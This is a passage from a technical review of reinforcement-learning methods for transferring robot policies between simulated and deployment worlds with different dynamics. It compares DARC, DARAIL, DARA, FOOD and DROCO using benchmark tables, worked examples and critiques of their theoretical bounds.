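| Small | 0.025 | 11% |

These shares are for one feature at a time. The walker has 17 observed features, each with its own noise, so even at the "large" level only about one deployment step in seven falls inside the practice range on all of them.

With large overlap, the methods performed fairly similarly. As the overlap shrank, DARC and importance weighting became much worse, while DADS did best on most tasks. DADS beat fine-tuning in nine of the 12 combinations of robot and overlap. The other three were on the half-cheetah, where fine-tuning matched DADS at large and medium overlap and beat it at small overlap. DADS also beat an agent trained only in deployment in six of the 12 cases, although that agent had a million deployment steps and DADS had about 100,000. These comparisons are based on learning curves averaged over five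 random seeds.

Removing either skewing or blending lowered performance considerably. Removing blending hurt most at medium and small overlap, as expected if blending fills gaps in support. But the comparisons did not include a version without the reward correction, so they don't show how much the log-ratio still contributes once the data have changed. Also, μ = 1 was chosen by comparing returns in deployment, which may not be possible in a real application.

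Blending suits the noise in these tests because the missing outcomes lie just beyond the practice range, so averages of practice and deployment transitions can fall between the two. It may not suit a door that opens only in deployment, since a transition halfway between passing through the door and hitting it might not be meaningful.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Support Realignment for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose TCE, a method for recorded data that uses practice data mainly as a source of states. One generative model learns states from both worlds, and another, trained only on deployment data, generates the next state. A third model infers the action that connects the two states. The policy can then train on many more states without copying the practice world's dynamics. In a half-cheetah test where the two robots had very different bodies, TCE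 discarded all the practice transitions but kept their states, and did much better than training on the deployment data alone.

This approach replaces one error with another. In Kim and colleagues' bound on the difference in return, one term measures the difference between the two worlds' dynamics, weighted by the share of practice transitions in the training data, and another measures the error in the generated transitions, weighted by their share. Generating from states farther from the deployment data widens the coverage, but the model's predictions of the deployment dynamics rest on less evidence there.

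## Why can a policy that scores well on the corrected reward fail when deployed?

DARC scores a policy only on the trajectories it produces in the practice world. A high score means these trajectories resemble good deployment trajectories. But the same actions have different effects in deployment, so the policy may produce different trajectories there. Guo and colleagues measured this difference by running trained DARC policies in both worlds.

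In one test, the practice half-cheetah had a faulty joint and the deployment robot was intact. The policy's average return was 6,995 during practice and 4,133 in deployment, where the optimum was 8,543. In another test, gravity was 1.5 times as strong in deployment. The return fell from 4,897 during practice to 653 in deployment, where the optimum was 6,894.

Each shortfall has two parts. With the faulty joint, the policy was already 1,548 below the deployment optimum while still in the practice world, and it lost another 2,862 when it was deployed. With stronger gravity, the two parts were 1,997 and 4,244. The two parts have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the other.

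### A fault in the wrong world

In their tests, Eysenbach and colleagues disabled joints only in the deployment robot. This setting suits DARC because a policy that learns during training not to use a joint behaves the same in training and deployment. When Guo and colleagues repeated this setting, DARC learned to keep its commands to the joint close to zero, and its returns in training and deployment were very similar.

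In the next experiment, the practice robot had the broken joint and the deployment robot was intact. The best deployment policy uses that joint, so it does badly on the practice robot. DARC's policy also learned arbitrary commands for the joint, which had no effect on the practice robot but moved the joint on the intact one.

The correction should discourage such commands, because a joint that ignores a large command reveals which world the robot is in. A small calculation shows why that may not be enough. Suppose a robot takes a single step and sends a command u to its only joint. A working joint moves by x = u, a broken one stays at x = 0, and the reward is −(x−1)². If ideal classifiers see the movement through Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average correction is −u²/(2σ²), whichever world has the fault. DARC also rewards entropy, so its ideal policy draws commands from a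 bell curve:

| World with the fault | σ | Average command | Return in practice | Return in deployment | Best possible in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 1 | 0.67 | −0.44 | −1 | −1 |
| Deployment | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.97 | −1 | −1 |
| Practice | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Practice | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −1.01 | 0 |

If the joint is broken in deployment, the policy's leftover commands to it do no harm because the joint ignores them. On a real robot they could still matter, since the joints' movements have to fit together. If the joint is broken only during practice, the commands average zero but vary, and the intact robot acts on that variation, which lowers its score. A stronger correction removes almost all of this loss, but it cannot remove the last one-point gap because practice provides no evidence that moving the joint would help.

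Guo and colleagues blame DARC's failure on its assumption that the best deployment policy also does well in the practice environment. In this example, the violated assumption explains the one-point gap but not the drop from practice to deployment.

DARC's theory does bound that drop, because DARC's policy is in the no-exploit set. Guo and colleagues keep this bound in their analysis, which shows that the other parts of DARC's loss have no useful bound once the assumption fails. The bound is so loose that their measurements are consistent with it. If the largest possible return is about 6,900, a total divergence of only 0.19 over the episode allows the drop of 4,244 under stronger gravity.

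In their work on deficient support, Le Pham Van and colleagues give a similar bound that averages the divergence over the states a policy meets in deployment. But DARC trains its policy only on states it meets during practice. If a few steps turn out slightly differently in deployment, the robot may reach states where it had little practice.

### The gap on other robots

The size of the gap depends on the robot and the change. These are DARC's average returns with a fault in the practice robot and with stronger gravity in deployment:

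| Change | Robot | DARC in practice | DARC in deployment | Reported optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty joint in practice | Ant | 5,197 | 4,280 | 6,183 |
| Faulty joint in practice | Walker | 3,896 | 2,669 | 3,899 |
| Faulty joint in practice | Reacher arm | −11.2 | −26.3 | −7.2 |
| Gravity × 1.5 | Ant | 2,170 | 1,587 | 5,320 |
| Gravity × 1.5 | Walker | 4,130 | 257 | 4,254 |
| Gravity × 1.5 | Reacher arm | −17.2 | −55.3 | −8.3 |

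The clearest example of this failure is the walker under stronger gravity. In training it came within 3% of the deployment optimum, but it lost 94% of its return when deployed. A robot can learn not to use one joint, but it can hardly avoid gravity, so the correction has few alternative behaviours to steer it towards.

Other changes did much less harm. When Guo and colleagues changed the density setting in the simulator, the half-cheetah's return fell by only about 5% in deployment, whether they halved the density or raised it by half. With the higher density, the ant's return fell by about 1%.

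### More data, a larger correction and milder faults

The gap might arise because the classifiers had too little deployment data. Guo and colleagues tested this by raising DARC's deployment experience from 20,000 steps to 50,000, with the fault in the practice robot. The half-cheetah's deployment return went from 4,133 to 4,037, the ant's from 4,280 to 4,342 and the walker's from 2,669 to 2,538. On the arm, going from 3,000 to 5,000 steps changed the return from −26.3 to −29.7. None of these changes is large compared with the variation between runs.

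This makes a shortage of data an unlikely cause, but the classifiers could still be too small. Guo and colleagues' classifiers had one hidden layer of 64 units, or 32 for the arm, while the original DARC classifiers had two layers of 256. A small network may underestimate the correction however much data it has.

The correction might also be too weak. Eysenbach and colleagues had suggested adjusting its weight according to how much the policy exploits the difference between the worlds. Guo and colleagues tried fixed weights of 1.5 and 2 instead of 1. In most cases, the returns in the two worlds moved closer together, but the deployment return fell. Doubling the weight would have raised the deployment return from −2 to −1.5 in the one-joint example, but on the full robots, increasing the weight evidently lost more reward than it saved. Guo and colleagues argue that a larger weight makes the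 policy favour similar behaviour in both worlds over high reward.

The third test varied how often the ant's joint failed during practice. As the probability of failure at each step rose from 0.2 to 0.5 and then 0.8, the gap widened and DARC's deployment return fell. When the joint never worked during practice, the deployment returns of both the ant and the walker were close to zero, and their practice returns were much lower than at 0.8.

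### Imitating DARC's own trajectories

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation Learning (DARAIL). If DARC's practice trajectories look like good deployment trajectories, a second policy could learn to imitate them in deployment. The second policy has to copy the sequence of states, because copying the actions would only recover the DARC policy.

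1. Train a policy with DARC and record 20 of its trajectories in the practice world.
2. Run a new policy in the practice world, and take one step in deployment for every 100 in practice.
3. Train a discriminator D(s,s') to output the probability that a pair of successive states came from the new policy and not from DARC. Weight the new policy's practice data by ρ = P_deployment/P_practice, so that they stand in for deployment data.
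4. Update the two classifiers that estimate ρ.
5. Improve the new policy on its practice transitions with soft actor-critic, using the reward r̂ + ρ(r − r̂). Here r is the true reward and r̂ = −log D, which is high for pairs that look like DARC's.

The reward in step 5 follows the pattern of doubly robust estimation, a technique for evaluating one policy with data from another. It starts with a rough estimate of the reward and adds the estimate's error, multiplied by the importance weight. The result is correct on average if either the estimate or the weights are correct.

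If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, the action that succeeds with probability 0.9 in practice and 0.3 in deployment has a true value of 0.3 in deployment. With a rough estimate of 0.5 for that value, a success in practice counts as 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.67 and a failure as 0.5 − 7 × 0.5 = −3. The average over practice outcomes is 0.3, and it would be the same with any other estimate.

This works because the rough estimate is the same for both outcomes. DARAIL's r̂ depends on the next state, so it can differ between outcomes. If r̂ is 0.8 for a success and 0.2 for a failure, the average is 0.66 instead of 0.3, even with perfect weights.

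A related technique, control variates, helps show the reason. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to learn from an inaccurate simulator. A control variate is a quantity that varies with the one of interest and has a known average. Subtracting it and adding back its average reduces noise without introducing bias. DARAIL in effect subtracts the deployment average of r̂, which is 0.38 here, but adds back its practice average of 0.74, which produces an error of 0.36.

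DARAIL's reward can be rearranged as ρr + (1−ρ)r̂. When a transition is equally likely in both worlds, ρ is 1 and, oddly, the demonstrations have no effect on its reward. With exact weights, the second term favours actions whose practice outcomes look more like DARC's than their deployment outcomes do. Imitation in deployment should instead favour actions whose deployment outcomes look like DARC's. The formula therefore gives little reason to credit DARAIL's results to imitation alone.

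### What the bound assumes

Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how far DARAIL's policy can fall short of the best deployment return. The limit is the sum of DARC's error in the practice world and the error of the imitation step. They replace the assumption that the best deployment policy does well in the practice world with three others: ρ never exceeds some number W, the discriminator's output is bounded, and combinations of discriminators can represent the true reward. The third assumption requires a reward that depends only on successive states, but the standard versions of these robot tasks also penalize large commands.

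The limit on ρ also fails in some of their tests because, as Hemo and colleagues also point out, the ratio between deterministic environments can be infinite. The half-cheetah's faulty joint never receives power during training. When a command powers it in deployment, the robot reaches a state that the same action cannot produce in training, so ρ is infinite. The ant's and walker's joints fail in only 80% of training steps, which keeps the ratio at about 5 or less. Clipping caps the computed weights at 100, but a clipped weight no longer equals the ratio.

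Even where the assumptions hold, the limit can be too loose to use. One term in the imitation error is

(6W+1)Δ√(log(4/δ)/(2m)),

where Δ bounds the discriminator, m is the number of demonstrated pairs and δ is the chance that the limit fails. With W = 100, Δ = 1, δ = 0.05 and 20 demonstrations of 1,000 steps, this term is about 6.3. It is meant to help limit a distance between two distributions that cannot exceed 2.

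The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the ideal DARC policy's trajectories in the practice environment are optimal for deployment, so that its reward plus entropy in that environment equals the best deployment return, but this need not be true.

Suppose a success is worth 100 and an agent has two actions. The first succeeds half the time in both the practice world and deployment. The second succeeds with probability 0.3 in the practice world and 0.9 in deployment, so ρ is never above 3. The corrected reward averages 50 for the first action and about 29 for the second, so DARC almost always chooses the first. A policy that perfectly imitates DARC's trajectories earns 50 in deployment, where the best return is 90. The loss is therefore 40, even though perfect training and unlimited data make every term in the bound essentially zero.

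The theorem therefore still requires DARC's practice return to match the deployment optimum, which is close to the assumption it was meant to remove. In the experiments, the two often differed. The ant's practice return was 41% of the reported optimum under stronger gravity and 10% under weaker gravity, although ordinary training error may account for some of the gap.

### DARAIL against DARC

DARAIL nevertheless did better than DARC in most tests. Each cell gives the average deployment return of DARC and then of DARAIL:

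| Change | Half-cheetah | Ant | Walker | Reacher arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty joint in practice | 4,133 / 7,067 | 4,280 / 5,357 | 2,669 / 4,366 | −26.3 / −13.7 |
| Gravity × 1.5 | 653 / 4,093 | 1,587 / 3,472 | 257 / 4,409 | −55.3 / −9.5 |
| Gravity × 0.5 | 1,686 / 5,485 or 4,093 | 2,058 / 990 | 706 / 878 | −13.0 / −12.2 |
| Density × 0.5 | 8,328 / 10,308 | 1,587 / 3,472 | 773 / 1,595 | −13.3 / −12.2 |
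| Density × 1.5 | 8,833 / 11,515 | 5,961 / 5,193 | 760 / 2,674 | −10.4 / −10.2 |

DARAIL has the higher mean in 18 of the 20 cases, and in 14 of them the difference exceeds the sum of the two standard deviations. On the half-cheetah with the faulty practice joint, DARAIL scores 7,067, close to the 6,995 that DARC earned in practice. It recovered what DARC lost on moving to deployment but remained below 8,543. That shortfall is unsurprising because DARAIL's policy also trains on the faulty robot, where it cannot learn what a working joint could do.

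DARAIL's clearest failure is on the ant under weaker gravity. DARC earned 348 in practice but 2,058 in deployment, so its practice trajectories were poor demonstrations. DARAIL earned 990, and the six other methods earned between 970 and 984. The standard ant task gives one point for each step the robot stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so all seven may have learned to do little more than stand still. DARC also had a higher mean than DARAIL on the ant at higher density, but that difference is within the variation between runs.

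Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. For the half-cheetah at half gravity, DARAIL's return is 5,485 ± 592 in one table and 4,093 ± 1,021 in another. The second figure is identical to the result at 1.5 times gravity, so it is probably a copying error. Both figures are well above DARC's, but only the first is higher than the 4,896 scored with importance-weighted losses. For the ant, DARC and DARAIL each have the same mean under stronger gravity as under lower density, but different standard deviations, so one of those rows may be wrong. The "optimal" return for the half-cheetah at higher density is listed as 6,309, but both methods easily exceeded it.

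DARAIL uses more deployment experience than DARC in total, because it trains DARC first and then a second policy. When each method was given 50,000 deployment steps and the fault was in the practice environment, DARAIL still scored higher on the half-cheetah (7,067 to 4,037) and the walker (4,366 to 2,538). On the ant, DARAIL scored 4,752 ± 872 and DARC 4,342 ± 42, which is too close to tell which is better. DARAIL's ant score in this comparison is also lower than the 5,357 ± 79 in the main results.

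Guo and colleagues also tested DARAIL without the true reward, leaving only weighted imitation. This version beat DARC in 11 of the 20 cases, compared with 18 for the full method, so much of DARAIL's advantage seems to come from the true reward. Imitating a policy trained in the practice environment without DARC's correction worked less well than imitating one trained with it. When the fault was in the deployment robot, where DARC already does well, DARAIL did about as well as DARC.

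DARAIL needs DARC to produce good practice trajectories, and a large change of dynamics can prevent that, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. For the ant and walker, they made the joint fail with probability 0.8 because DARC's practice returns were too low when the joint never worked. Their main results for those two robots therefore don't show whether DARAIL can cope with a permanent fault.

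## How does the correction compare with other methods for mismatched dynamics?

DARC and DARAIL both collect experience from the deployment world while they train. DARA, a 2022 method by Liu, Zhang and Wang, applies the same correction when the learner cannot interact with either world and has only recordings, with a large set from the practice world and a small one from the deployment world. In one of their examples, a doctor may have few records of one patient but many of others with the same illness, who respond somewhat differently to treatment.

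### Correcting recorded rewards

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings. The usual difficulty is that the policy may choose actions missing from the recordings, and no new experience corrects an overestimate of their value. Offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to recorded actions or lower the estimated value of unrecorded ones. Neither precaution helps when the dynamics change, because a recorded action can have a different effect in deployment.

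DARA adds three steps before ordinary offline training:

1. Train a transition classifier and a state-action classifier on the two sets of recordings.
2. For each practice transition, estimate log P_deployment − log P_practice and clip it to between −10 and 10.
3. Multiply the result by a weight η, which is 0.1 in the main experiments, and add it to the recorded reward.

An offline algorithm then trains on both sets together, with the deployment rewards unchanged.

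Liu, Zhang and Wang assume that both worlds are deterministic, so the true log-ratio is either zero or infinite. Besides guarding against bad estimates, the clip therefore works with η to set the penalty for a mismatch, which is at most one point of reward per step.

DARA changes only the practice rewards, so even a uniform penalty can affect which policy it favours. If every practice transition lost one point and γ were 0.99, a policy that stayed among the practice data forever would lose 100 points of discounted return compared with one that stayed among the deployment data. DARA can therefore favour behaviour from the deployment recordings even when the classifiers cannot rank the practice transitions. DARC avoids this in episodes of fixed length because it trains its policy only on practice data.

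Training on deployment recordings also reduces the bias against helpful changes. Liu, Zhang and Wang tested DARA on a small map with an obstacle that existed only in the practice world. When they trained the policy on 100,000 practice transitions and no deployment data, DARA did not find the short path through the obstacle's position. It gradually found that path as they added between 1,000 and 10,000 random deployment transitions.

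### How much the correction adds

The main tests use three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and the half-cheetah. The deployment data are a tenth of a standard dataset from D4RL, a public collection of recordings. The practice data come from a robot with a different body mass or with noise in its joints. Liu, Zhang and Wang tried six offline algorithms on four kinds of dataset, from random behaviour to a mixture that includes expert behaviour. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

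Averaging their results for the hopper and walker with changed mass gives:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All the deployment data | 36.1 |
| A tenth of the deployment data | 14.5 |
| A tenth, plus uncorrected practice data | 19.9 |
| A tenth, plus corrected practice data | 25.0 |

Cutting the deployment data by 90% lowered the score by 21.6 points. Adding practice data recovered about a quarter of that loss, and correcting its rewards recovered another quarter. The correction raised the score in 44 of the 48 combinations of robot, dataset and algorithm. On the half-cheetah with joint noise, it did so in 17 of 24 cases.

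The gain from the correction varied widely. With conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the value of unfamiliar actions, the correction raised one hopper score from 53.6 to 99.7. With batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which keeps the policy near recorded actions, the correction raised the walker's score on the same kind of dataset only from 55.2 to 57.2.

DARA also did better than fine-tuning, which meant training on practice data and then on the deployment data, in 67 of 80 comparisons. For three of the algorithms on the hopper, adding the log-ratio beat importance weighting in 11 of 12 cases. Guo and colleagues found that importance weighting tended to do better when the learner could keep collecting data, so the better choice seems to depend on the task and the rest of the algorithm.

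Another test replaced the classifiers with learned models of both worlds and took the ratio of their predictions. On the hopper, the average score was 23.6 with the models and 24.3 with the classifiers, so avoiding a dynamics model brought little benefit on this robot, whose state has only 11 numbers. The benefit could be larger for robots with more complex states.

The results depend heavily on η. These are averages over the four hopper datasets and four of the algorithms:

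| η | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 19.3 |
| 0.05 | 20.8 |
| 0.1 | 24.0 |
| 0.2 | 17.9 |
| 0.5 | 15.4 |

Doubling η from its best value made the result worse than using no correction. For BCQ, 0.1 was the only tested value that improved the average. This sensitivity is a serious practical problem because someone who has only recordings cannot run several policies in deployment to find the right η.

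Scores also fell with less deployment data. With BCQ on the hopper's medium-expert dataset, the scores were 84.2, 65.1 and 55.6 when using 10%, 5% and 1% of the deployment data. With CQL on the walker's medium-expert dataset, the score fell from 93.3 at 10% to about zero at 5%. These tests reduce the data for the classifiers and the policy at the same time, so they don't show which is affected more.

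### A test on a physical robot

Liu, Zhang and Wang also tested DARA on a physical four-legged robot with 12 joints. They collected one or two million steps in a simulator and 30,000 on the real robot. The robot could not measure its own position, so the real data had no rewards and could not be used for fine-tuning. DARA could still use that data to train the classifiers, and the policy then learned only from simulator data with corrected rewards.

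This table gives the average distance in metres that the robot covered in 300 steps on ground with obstacles:

| Simulator data | Algorithm | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | BCQ | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Medium and expert | BCQ | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| Medium, replay and expert | BCQ | 1.27 | 1.55 |
| Medium | CQL | 0.92 | 1.40 |
| Medium and expert | CQL | 0.77 | 1.32 |

The correction helped in all five cases. The published average gains, 25.9% for BCQ and 30.9% for CQL, are too low because they count datasets without a result as a gain of zero. Excluding those datasets raises the averages to about 34% and 62%. However, the published distances have no measure of spread.

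The correction helped less on flat ground. It raised BCQ's best result from 2.16 to 2.47 metres but barely changed CQL's results. With the weakest simulator data, neither algorithm learned to walk there, with or without the correction.

### Five trajectories from deployment

Daoudi and colleagues tested DARC with far less deployment data. Each learner started from a policy fully trained in the practice world and received five deployment trajectories, a total of 500 steps for a pendulum and 1,000 for each of the other robots. They ran DARC themselves, choosing its noise level separately for each task, and compared it with their own method, Few-shOt Off Dynamics (FOOD). These are the average deployment returns:

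| Change in deployment | Practice only | DARC | FOOD | Action noise | Trained in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, gravity | −1,964 | −3,511 | −2,327 | −2,312 | −406 |
| Half-cheetah, broken joint | 1,793 | 2,501 | 3,921 | 3,341 | 5,844 |
| Minitaur, broken joint | 7.4 | 12.6 | 16.9 | 7.8 | 20.8 |
| Half-cheetah, heavier | 3,797 | 4,165 | 4,519 | 7,443 | 11,233 |
| Ant, broken joint | 5,519 | 5,446 | 6,135 | 3,231 | 6,535 |
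| Half-cheetah, friction | 1,427 | 3,302 | 3,289 | 6,277 | 9,455 |
| Minitaur, realistic motors | 8.9 | 3.2 | 17.6 | 6.4 | 27.1 |
| Ant, broken leg | 1,901 | 2,305 | 2,977 | 2,611 | 6,430 |

(The Minitaur is a small four-legged robot.) DARC improved on the uncorrected policy in five of the eight tasks. In the median task, by these averages, it closed about 7% of the gap between that policy and one trained in the deployment environment, though the paper reports 4%. FOOD closed 36% of the gap.

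DARC did much worse than no correction on the pendulum and on the Minitaur with realistic motors. The Minitaur's practice simulator assumes that a motor's torque is proportional to its current. Daoudi and colleagues suggest that DARC does poorly when the dynamics differ slightly everywhere, because a policy can't avoid those differences as it can avoid using a broken joint.

The test also put DARC at a disadvantage. All its deployment data came from the starting policy, whereas DARC normally keeps collecting data as its policy changes. Daoudi and colleagues also removed deployment trajectories that went badly. This makes sense for FOOD, which imitates the trajectories, but it can remove evidence that DARC's classifiers need. Suppose an action always succeeds in the practice environment but only 30% of the time in deployment. The correction for a success should be ln 0.3, or about −1.2. If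 the failed trajectories are missing, every remaining attempt succeeds and the correction is zero.

FOOD adds an imitation reward to the task reward, using the deployment trajectories as demonstrations. In the version shown here, a discriminator compares whole transitions from the two worlds. Like the output of a transition classifier used alone, its output also depends on how often each world's data contain a given state and action. DARC uses a state-action classifier to remove this dependence, but FOOD keeps it. FOOD therefore also rewards the policy for staying near the five deployment trajectories. This is useful when there is little evidence about other states and actions, but it can keep the policy from finding better behaviour. On the heavier half-cheetah and the one with changed friction, adding random noise to the actions during training did much better than either method. That approach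 does not train on deployment data, although the researchers tuned the amount of noise for each task.

### A common benchmark

Most papers on mismatched dynamics build their own test worlds, which makes their results hard to compare. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, therefore created a shared benchmark with single-file implementations of many methods. Each world can be either a simulator that the learner may run or a fixed set of recordings. The tasks are:

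- 80 tasks with four walking or running robots, whose friction or gravity changes to between 0.1 and 5 times its original value, or whose joints or body parts change;
- 18 tasks in which an ant robot has to reach a goal in a maze with a changed layout;
- 24 tasks with a robotic hand, in which finger joints keep only a half, a quarter or an eighth of their range, or finger segments shrink by the same factors.

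When a learner has only recordings from the deployment world, it gets 5,000 transitions, or 10,000 in the mazes. DARA had much more data in its own tests, which used a tenth of a D4RL dataset, often about 100,000 transitions.

Lyu and colleagues ran DARC where the learner could use both simulators and DARA where it had only recordings from both. For the mixed cases they included H2O, which uses the classifiers' ratio as an importance weight. Overall, they found that no method is best across all kinds of change. The benchmark doesn't test the move from a simulator to a physical robot, because both of its worlds are simulated.

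The maze and hand tasks remain difficult for the whole field. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that DARA, three other methods and their own all struggled to achieve meaningful results on these tasks. Simple grids such as the longer-wall maze can make adaptation look easier than it is. The benchmark's ant must coordinate eight joints as well as navigate the maze, and it earns a reward only when it reaches the goal.

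### DARA against uncorrected data

Qiao and colleagues compare their method, DROCO, with DARA and other methods on 32 pairs of datasets. The deployment data are a tenth of a D4RL dataset for the half-cheetah, hopper, walker or ant. The practice data, about a million transitions, come from a robot with restricted joints or a different body shape. Most of the restricted joints keep only 1% of their range, though one of the hopper's keeps 0.1% and another 40%.

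Qiao and colleagues ran all the baselines, using the benchmark's code for DARA with its original η of 0.1 and its clip at ±10. The table gives each method's total score over 16 pairs for each kind of change, averaged over five seeds. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is an ordinary offline algorithm that trains on the pooled data without allowing for the change:

| Method | What it does with practice data | Changed joints | Changed body | Training time |
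|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Uses it unchanged | 925.4 | 981.6 | 5 h 24 min |
| DARA | Corrects rewards with two classifiers | 923.0 | 981.1 | 6 h 13 min |
| BOSA | Ignores outcomes that a model of deployment finds unlikely | 774.5 | 702.9 | 5 h 49 min |
| IGDF | Keeps and weights transitions with a high learned score | 964.3 | 1,012.7 | 6 h 56 min |
| OTDF | Keeps and weights transitions close to the deployment data | 969.8 | 1,025.1 | 9 h 17 min |
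| DROCO | Adjusts values with a model of deployment | 1,105.2 | 1,166.4 | 7 h 26 min |

DARA's totals are almost identical to IQL's, so the correction made almost no overall difference in these tests. DARA scored higher than IQL on 13 pairs, lower on 18, and tied on one.

In DARA's own tests, by contrast, the correction nearly always helped. Both sets of experiments altered the practice robot and deployed the standard one, so the direction of the change cannot explain the difference. The fixed η is a more likely explanation, since the best value in the original tests lay in a narrow range and Qiao and colleagues used different changes of dynamics. The classifiers may also have produced corrections close to zero, as Le Pham Van and colleagues saw with an ant under changed gravity.

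DROCO's lead also calls for some caution, because Qiao and colleagues chose its two main settings separately for each pair of datasets but kept DARA's fixed. The comparisons are independent of DARA's inventors but not neutral, since Jiafei Lyu is an author of both the benchmark and DROCO and led the work on OTDF.

### What the rivals do instead

Filtering methods discard practice transitions that look unlikely in deployment. IGDF trains a network to pick out the real next state of a deployment transition when it is mixed with next states from the practice data. With an ideal network, the score is proportional to P_deployment(s'|s,a) divided by how common s' is in the practice data. This is also a likelihood ratio, but it does not include P_practice(s'|s,a), the probability that the same action leads to s' in the practice world.

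Filters work well when the dynamics are nearly deterministic and part of the practice data is accurate. They can beat a reward correction there because they remove bad transitions completely, whatever the scale of the reward. They work less well when outcomes are random. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.9 in practice and 0.3 in deployment, and a filter drops outcomes whose deployment probability is below some threshold. No threshold gives the correct success rate of 30% in the filtered data. A threshold below 0.3 keeps every outcome, so the rate stays at 90%, while a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 keeps only the failures, so the rate falls to zero.

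OTDF measures how far each practice transition is from the deployment data. PAR, another method in the benchmark, penalises practice transitions according to how much the two worlds differ in a learned representation. These methods should have an advantage when every transition changes slightly, as with a small change of mass, because a distance can stay small where the exact log-ratio would be infinite. But a small physical difference can still have large consequences, such as a fall, which the distance alone doesn't measure.

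**Learned models.** DROCO trains seven models of the deployment dynamics. For each practice transition, they predict where the same action would lead in deployment, and DROCO takes the lowest value V among the predicted states. The value it uses for the next state is

(1−β) × V(recorded next state) + β × (lowest predicted V).

Unlike the log-ratio, this depends on whether a difference matters for future reward and whether it helps or hurts. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 in the earlier maze, where the door is jammed only during practice. In the practice recording, pushing the door leaves the robot at the start, which has a value of −7 if the robot then takes the seven-step route. If the models correctly predict that the door opens, the predicted next state is the goal, which has a value of 0. With β = 1, DROCO therefore learns that pushing the door is worthwhile, whereas DARC's correction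 would penalise the attempt.

This requires enough deployment data for the models to learn that the door opens. Where the models disagree, DROCO is cautious and takes the lowest value. In half of the 32 tests β was only 0.1, so the recorded practice outcome had nine tenths of the weight. Some of DROCO's lead may therefore come from its other changes, such as a loss that limits the influence of very large errors in the practice data.

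Classifiers are most attractive when states are too complex to model well, some behaviour avoids the mismatch, and deployment data have no rewards. The physical quadruped's deployment data, for example, had no rewards. Not needing rewards is an advantage mainly over fine-tuning and other methods that learn directly from deployment returns, since FOOD and filters such as IGDF can also use deployment transitions without rewards to judge the practice data.

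### What carries over to imitation

The learners in all these comparisons are given the reward, so the results test the log-ratio but not how DYNAIL combines it with a discriminator. The results still raise concerns about using the log-ratio in imitation, because DARC closed little of the gap with five deployment trajectories, and DYNAIL's classifiers had 40 demonstrations.

The sensitivity to η may be easier to manage in imitation, because DYNAIL's learner can act in its own world and choose η by comparing its transitions with the expert's, while DARA's learner cannot run its policy anywhere. The type of change also matters, since DARC tends to do best with damaged joints or legs, which make up most of DYNAIL's tests, but has had trouble with changes of gravity, which AdaptDICE's tests include.

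The quadruped policy learned from simulator rewards, so its results don't establish how well the correction works for imitation on physical robots. Cao, Hao and colleagues tested imitation on a physical arm, but they used feasibility scores instead of a transition-likelihood ratio.
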